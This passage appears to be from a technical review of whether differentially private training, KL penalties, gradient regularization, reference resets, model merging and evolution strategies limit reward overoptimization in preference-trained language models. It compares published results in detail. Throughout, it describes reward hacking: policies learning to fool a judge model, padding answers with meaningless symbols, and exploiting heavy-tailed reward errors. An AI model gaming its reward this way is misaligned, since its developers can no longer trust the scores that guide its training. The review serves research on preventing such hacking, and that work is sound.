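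| Optimizer | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AdamW | 1.493 | 1.702 | 1.881 | 1.880 | 1.874 | 1.873 |
| DP-SGD | 1.498 | 1.589 | 1.686 | 1.612 | 1.602 | 1.647 |

Both rows peak at ε = 3, a moderate amount of noise, and score higher there than without privacy. Taken at face value, the DP-SGD row is the best published support for the idea that private training can limit overoptimization, because an outside reward model did the scoring. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise may help the model explore, by analogy with Langevin algorithms.

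These results deserve little weight, however. The difference between ε = 3 and no privacy is 0.039 points with DP-SGD and 0.009 with private AdamW, and the paper gives no error bars or repeat runs. The DP-SGD score falls from ε = 3 to ε = 10 and then rises again without noise, which wouldn't happen if private training simply limited overoptimization. The paper describes training at ε = 0 as almost purely random updates, yet that setting scored higher than ε = 1 with both optimizers.

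The method as written also departs from standard private training. It clips the gradient of the whole batch, which doesn't limit any one example's weight within the batch, and then adds noise without dividing by the batch size. By the paper's formula, the noise in each parameter at ε = 3 has a standard deviation about seven times the maximum length of the whole clipped gradient. An 8-billion-parameter model would be unlikely to improve under that much noise.

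The paper's text and tables also give different scores for the same runs. For the third model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the PPO score is exactly 0.0250 below the DPO score in all 16 comparisons that use private Adam or DP-SGD. Separate training runs would almost never produce the same gap every time. It isn't safe to rely on the peak until someone reproduces it.

### Noise without clipping

A newer method adds noise to the policy's updates but doesn't clip them. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the preference label and treat the prompt and responses as public. The DPO gradient for one comparison is

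−λψv.

Here v is the score function of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the policy's implicit reward favours the rejected response. Swapping the label changes ψ to ψ − 1 and leaves v alone. It is therefore enough to randomize ψ, by replacing it with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

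The new value still averages ψ. At ε = 1 and ψ = 0.5, for example, it is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. So more than a quarter of the comparisons push the policy towards the rejected response, while the rest push it harder than usual towards the preferred one.

Unlike DP-SGD's noise, this noise moves the policy only along directions that change the probabilities of the two responses, so it doesn't build up in millions of unrelated directions. The method doesn't clip gradients, so a comparison with a very large gradient keeps its full weight and receives proportionally more noise. If clipping is what restrains exploits, this method lacks that restraint.

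Jiang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed private baselines, including DP-SGD, on three preference benchmarks with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from clipping and uniform noise, because DP-SGD had the harder task of providing a stronger guarantee that covered the prompt and both responses. They also trained for a single pass over the data, which may not be long enough for overoptimization to begin.

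Studies differ in which stage of training they make private. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) trains reward models with DP-SGD, uses them to create artificial comparisons, and then runs DPO on those comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. As in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the noise affects the proxy but is not added to the policy's updates.

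*PrivMedChat* (2026) uses DP-SGD in every stage of training a medical chatbot, including for both the policy and the network that estimates its advantages. Its reward model learns to score physicians' answers above non-experts' answers. It could learn to recognize a physician's style instead of sound advice, and that error would be present in every comparison. The chatbot would so be a demanding test of whether noise in the policy stage limits overoptimization, if the reward model stayed the same while the noise varied.

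### What the studies recorded

Claim 3 is that private training gives more true reward at the same divergence or the same proxy reward. Testing it requires measurements of true reward, proxy reward, and divergence from the same runs. None of the experiments with published scores discussed above reports all three.

| Experiment | Private stages | True reward | KL divergence | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
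| Wu and colleagues, sentiment | supervised and policy | no | no | yes |
| Wu and colleagues, summaries | all three | approximated by a non-private reward model | no | no |
| Cho and Sun, invented task | reward, policy or both | combined with KL | combined with true reward | no |
| Cho and Sun, Gemma | reward, policy or both | no | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, sentiment | reward | yes, from a second classifier | yes | no |
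| Zhang and colleagues, summaries | reward | win rate judged by GPT-4 | no | no |
| Chen and colleagues | policy, with or without reward | approximated by an outside reward model | no | no |

None of these studies varies clipping and noise separately in the policy stage, and no other published study appears to have done so while tracking true reward against divergence.

The missing experiment could use existing tools. Wu and colleagues already train a policy privately against a fixed public classifier, so the proxy can stay the same at every noise level. Zhang and colleagues already have a second classifier for the same kind of film review and take measurements every 10 steps. The experiment could combine the two setups, record the proxy score as well, and set C and σC independently. The second classifier might also reward a row of hearts, so people would still have to read some of the reviews.

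## KL penalties compared with regularization in the optimizer

A KL penalty is the usual defence against overoptimization, and it takes much less compute than adding noise and clipping per-example gradients. Private training would therefore be worth using only if it improved the true reward in a way that a penalty can't. Researchers have compared KL penalties with several changes to the update rule, including evolution strategies, which add random noise to the parameters.

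### When the penalty lets a large error through

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses that the reward model scores fairly accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that it can fail completely. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and whether the penalty fails depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−kt) with k > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

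Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy, except that a share c/t of its responses have errors above t. Those responses raise the average proxy reward by about c or more. If the reference policy gives such responses with probability q(t), the KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) log[(c/t)/q(t)].

The table gives this divergence for two policies that both gain at least 10 points.

| Chance of an error above t, q(t) | Errors above 1,000 in 1% of responses | Errors above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of responses |
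|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) | 0.16 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| e^(−t) (light-tailed) | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| e^(−t²/2) (light-tailed, close to normal) | 5,000 nats | 5 million nats |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can gain any amount of it with almost no KL divergence, so raising λ doesn't prevent this. A light-tailed true reward barely changes, because the policy still gives ordinary responses nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues show that the same result holds for language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text.

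With light tails, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the ideal penalized policy's true reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero. This appears to conflict with Gao's experiments, where true reward fell as policies moved away from the reference. The most likely reason is that the independence assumption fails, and Kwa and colleagues accept that it seems to fail in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on the longest answers, which may also be among the worst.

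They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. A search for token sequences that this model would score too highly raised the score only from 0.33 to 2.24, and the chat model would almost never write the sequence the search found. Writing that sequence 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence from the chat model by about 13 nats and the average score by about 0.02 points. These tests measured the scores, not their errors, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors.

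Heavy tails aren't necessary for overoptimization either. The judge in Ackermann's maths experiment could only give scores from 1 to 5, so the scores couldn't be heavy-tailed, yet the policy's accuracy still collapsed.

Clipping still has its clearest advantage over a KL penalty when the reward error is heavy-tailed. Per-example clipping limits a rare exploit's influence on each update, however large its reward, whereas the exploit adds little to the KL penalty. Capping the reward, as Kwa and colleagues recommend, could provide much of the same protection without adding noise.

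### When the policy drops good responses

A policy can also lose most of the reference policy's range of responses while staying close to it by the penalty's measure. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with a 7-billion-parameter maths model whose final answers were checked automatically. They trained the model until its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked at 37.1%, then made that checkpoint the reference policy and continued training with different penalties. Without a penalty, accuracy started to fall immediately. Penalties of λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A penalty of λ = 1 prevented it, but the policy also stopped improving.

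Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so it rises when the policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, but hardly rises when the policy drops likely ones. Suppose the reference policy uses 20 approaches to a problem equally often. A policy that uses only one of them has a divergence of log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.3 points at λ = 0.1 and 0.003 points at λ = 0.001. The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses and would be infinite. In their runs, a stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual divergence but had much less effect on the reverse one, which is consistent with the policy collapsing onto a few shortcuts.

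Their remedy adds a correct response from the reference policy to every group of responses the policy learns from. It also replaces the penalty with an objective for a mixture of the two policies. Accuracy on AIME24 rose from 37.1% to 43.0% in 200 further steps. They chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which inflates that figure, but accuracy on the next year's problems also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1%. Adding the correct responses was enough to stop the collapse, but the mixture objective alone did not stop it.

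DP-SGD has no such anchor. Once a policy stops giving a response, that response disappears from its training batches. The gradient then can't directly reinforce it, whether or not the gradient is clipped, and noise could bring it back only by chance.

The reward in these runs was based on a correct check of the answer, so the failure is closer to overfitting than to exploiting a flawed proxy. But differential privacy's limit on overfitting applies only to new problems from the same source as the training problems, and the AIME problems came from a different source.

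Developers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the Chinese model GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 dropped it, while Moonshot kept it for Kimi K2. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 used a very weak penalty, λ = 0.001, and DAPO, a popular training algorithm, has none. Most of these examples involve reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards, where developers have less reason to worry about errors in the reward, so they are compatible with Lambert's statement that most implementations of preference training still had the penalty in 2026.

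### Gradient regularization in place of a penalty

The most direct comparison between a KL penalty and a change to the optimizer comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged how often each trained policy beat a set of reference responses.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
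|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization, without any KL penalty, came first at every size. All the runs used early stopping based on the win rate during training, so a method couldn't win simply by happening to end near its best point. This suggests that gradient regularization reached a higher peak. However, the paper doesn't give the KL divergence of these runs, so we can't tell whether the reward–KL frontier rose.

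The tuning looks fair to the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tried five KL penalty strengths on each of the two smaller models and two on the largest. For gradient regularization, they tried three strengths on each of the smaller models and one on the largest. They also tuned the learning rate for each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which gave 5 × 10⁻⁶ for gradient regularization and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the KL penalty.

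Chance is a bigger concern, because the runs behind the 6.4-point lead at 3 billion parameters were not repeated. The results at 1.5 billion come from three runs of the entire pipeline from supervised fine-tuning onwards, each with its own starting policy and reward model.

| Pipeline | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
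| 3, with the most accurate reward model | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all three pipelines, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. Reference resets beat it only in the pipeline with the most accurate reward model. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that gradient regularization is more robust to a weak reward model. A method that limits overoptimization should have this robustness, but the evidence comes from only three pipelines, which differed in their starting policies as well as their reward models.

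The GSM8K maths experiments used two kinds of reward. One came from a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, and the other came from the small judge model that policies had learned to fool. Both also gave some points for format. The table shows true accuracy on test problems, and the figures for trained 0.5-billion-parameter models are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Rule, 0.5 billion | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
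|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

If gradient regularization worked only by preventing exploits, it should have helped much less with the rule-based reward, which leaves little to exploit. The results at 1.5 billion parameters fit this, with a lead over the KL penalty of 3.3 points with the rule and 12.3 with the judge. At 0.5 billion, however, the lead was 12.0 points with the rule and only grew to 16.8 with the judge. With the rule at this smaller size, the KL penalty did worse than no regularization, so λ = 0.05 was probably too strong. Ackermann and colleagues tuned neither λ nor the strength of gradient regularization for these maths runs. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization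 and for unregularized training, and again chose the higher one for gradient regularization. The judge results are good evidence that gradient regularization prevents a collapse, but the size of its lead over a well-tuned KL penalty is uncertain.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix also counts against a general advantage for gradient regularization over KL penalties. On the Reddit summarization task, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a gold reward model as the judge, the best of 12 gradient-regularization settings won 58.4% of comparisons. Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary training with a KL penalty won 62.2% with the same model and task. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, and each setting had only one seed.

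Gradient regularization and DP-SGD both act on the update instead of the reward, and both respond to large gradients. In the judge experiments without regularization, the gradient norm rose as the policy began to fool the judge. If the gradients of single examples also grew, clipping at a fixed threshold would have shortened more of them at that point. However, gradient regularization compares gradients at two nearby points to find the direction in which they shrink, whereas clipping and privacy noise do not use this information. Gradient regularization also adds little to the total training time. In one set-up, it raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

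### Resetting the reference policy

In the same summarization task, replacing the reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps raised the win rate of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that of the 2.8-billion-parameter model from 68.5% to 76.4%. These resets also helped a small Qwen model but made almost no difference to a larger one, whose win rate was 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

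In theory, resets should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Each phase ideally multiplies a response's probability by the same factor, exp(r/λ), up to a constant. After k phases the total factor is exp(kr/λ), the same as for a single run with penalty λ/k. Five phases at λ = 0.3 should therefore match one run at λ = 0.06. But when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two, resets gave a higher gold reward at a similar proxy reward. A penalty that weakened on the same schedule, without resets, did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets.

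They also plotted gold reward against KL divergence for the 1-billion-parameter model, and resets did better than every fixed penalty strength they tried. The evidence therefore favours resets at equal divergence as well as at similar proxy reward. Claim 3 would require the same evidence for noise and clipping. The two methods had the same ideal policy in theory, so the improvement presumably came from the path training took. That makes it more plausible that some change to the optimizer can raise the frontier.

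Resets worked better with longer phases between them, which fits the explanation Ackermann and colleagues favour, that the policy has to settle in a flat region before each reset. DP-SGD adds noise of constant size at every step, which would tend to disturb that settling, so these results don't make it a likely candidate for limiting overoptimization.

### Restricting the direction of updates

Another approach restricts the direction of parameter updates. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of these updates change much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. The paper's method therefore projects each gradient onto a small set of directions taken from a clean reference. In maths experiments, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's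 real performance.

Like clipping, the projection can shorten a gradient but never lengthen it. Clipping, however, keeps the direction of each example's gradient, even if that is the direction of an exploit. Privacy noise is even less like the projection. If a policy had a million parameters and the trusted set contained 100 directions, only 0.01% of the noise's squared length would fall within that set on average.

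### Merging with the starting model

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, anchor every update to the fine-tuned model that training starts from. Write Δ for the step that Adam would take, and τ for the difference in parameters between the fine-tuned model and the pretrained model it came from. One version of their update is

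θ ← θ + (1 − w) F(Δ) + w F(τ),

where F keeps a random fraction of the entries and sets the others to zero. The weight w is tiny. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, which gave the best average on benchmarks, 1,000 steps would add at most 0.05% of τ.

Three models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters were trained with DPO on about 61,000 comparisons. Regularization in the optimizer raised the average benchmark score by 0.5 to 1.3 points over ordinary AdamW. It also raised the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, by 0.12 to 0.24. Adjusting the KL penalty instead raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 to 1.0 points, but its effect on MT-Bench ranged from −0.23 to +0.08.

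The difference was larger when the KL penalty was almost absent (λ = 0.001). The model trained with AdamW fell to 6.25 on MT-Bench, below the starting model's score. With a second version of the merging optimizer, which keeps the largest entries instead of random ones, the score stayed above 6.9, about where it had started. Lu and colleagues were mainly studying the loss of existing abilities and had no gold reward to plot against divergence, so this result suggests protection against overoptimization but doesn't establish it.

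The random dropping is a kind of noise, and training remained stable even when it removed 99.95% of each step. But the method doesn't scale up the remaining entries, so the average step was 2,000 times smaller, and slow movement alone might explain the stability. The dropping also can't move a parameter whose step is zero, whereas DP-SGD adds noise of the same size to every parameter regardless of its gradient.

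A simpler method merges the two models once, after training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, averaged the parameters from before and after preference training. In experiments using PPO, they compared averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Stronger penalties preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's ability in tasks such as reading and translation, but averaging preserved more than the penalties did at the same reward. Averaging also gave a better trade-off between reward and ability than almost all the other methods they tried, including early stopping and penalties on the distance between parameters.

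The rewards in that comparison came from a reward model, so they don't show what happened to the true reward. In one check with an outside judge, averaging with different weights for different layers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 8.1% to 9.3% and improved its reading score.

Averaging could also undo some overoptimization after training. On the illustrative curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a policy at 80 nats has a true reward of 1.1. Moving its parameters halfway back to the start would cut the divergence to roughly 20 nats, where the curve peaks at 1.8. This assumes that the averaged policy lies on the same curve, and the developer would still have to know how far back to go. Unlike privacy noise, averaging moves the policy towards a known good model. If the starting model is public, averaging could be combined with private training without further privacy loss, but it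 would shrink the noise and the learning by the same proportion.

### Searching with random noise

Evolution strategies look most like a test of whether parameter noise prevents reward hacking. At each step, the method makes N copies of the policy, adds different Gaussian noise to the parameters of each, and measures the copies' rewards. The update is

θ ← θ + (η/N) Σ Z_n ε_n,

where sε_n is the noise added to copy n, s is its size, and Z_n is that copy's reward after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The policy therefore moves towards the noise that worked well. On average, the update follows the gradient of the reward blurred over perturbations of size s, which penalizes sharp peaks.

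*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies with N = 30 to make a 7-billion-parameter model more concise. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Policies trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by writing a few meaningless symbols when the KL coefficient λ was 0 or 0.01, but not when it was larger. Evolution strategies had no KL penalty, yet produced no such answers in four runs at each of two settings.

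They also reached similar proxy rewards at lower divergence. One setting scored 0.919 at 0.81 nats, while the best GRPO setting scored 0.911 at 1.59 nats. Qiu and colleagues think reward hacking was absent mainly because the method optimizes a distribution of nearby models, and the models around an exploit usually score badly. They also suggest that the noise smooths a jagged reward, but call this a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. The experiment covers one simple reward, and they identified the exploits by looking at the answers instead of measuring the true reward.

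DP-SGD lacks the averaging that both explanations depend on. It never measures the reward of many perturbed copies at one step, so it can't separate good perturbations from bad ones. Qiu and colleagues also used perturbations of 0.001 or 0.0015 per parameter, about 2,000 times the noise in one step of the earlier DP-SGD example.

Two later papers found drawbacks to evolution strategies. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a number puzzle, and tracked its score on an older test of common sense. The puzzle score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the common-sense score kept falling and ended about 10% below its peak. GRPO caused no such decline. It also scored slightly higher on the puzzle, with 56.4% against 53.0% for evolution strategies, whereas Qiu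 and colleagues had reported 14.8% for GRPO and 37.3% for evolution strategies with the same model. Differences in the GRPO implementation or its tuning may explain the discrepancy.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the forgetting with the same arithmetic that governs privacy noise. In a direction that doesn't affect the reward, each update is just the average of N random numbers times η, so the parameters take a random walk. With P parameters and T steps, its length is about

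η√(TP/N).

For a 4-billion-parameter model with η = 0.00075, N = 30 and T = 100, the formula gives a displacement of 87. The measured displacement was 87.3, while GRPO moved the parameters by only 1.0. After 400 steps on four tasks, the formula gives 173 and the measured displacement was 173.0, so nearly all of the movement was random.

DP-SGD's noise in plain gradient descent follows the same formula, with σC/B in place of 1/√N. At the earlier settings, 100 steps on 4 billion parameters would move the policy only about 0.37. The model that Hoy and colleagues trained tolerated a much larger change. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, whereas GRPO raised the score to 78.3%, but the model became slightly better at following instructions. Privacy noise at the earlier settings would therefore probably do little damage, but it would also be too small to provide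 much of the blurring that might keep a policy away from exploits.

The random movement also changed behaviour on tasks that weren't part of the current training. In one case, training on maths moved the policy's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and 0.01 nats with GRPO. Across three seeds, the average shift on other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task with evolution strategies and 23% with GRPO, though the seeds varied widely. On the first task, evolution strategies had moved the policy less than GRPO, by 0.21 nats against 0.38. An experiment with DP-SGD should therefore also measure divergence on unrelated prompts, because noise could change the policy's behaviour there while barely changing it on the training prompts.
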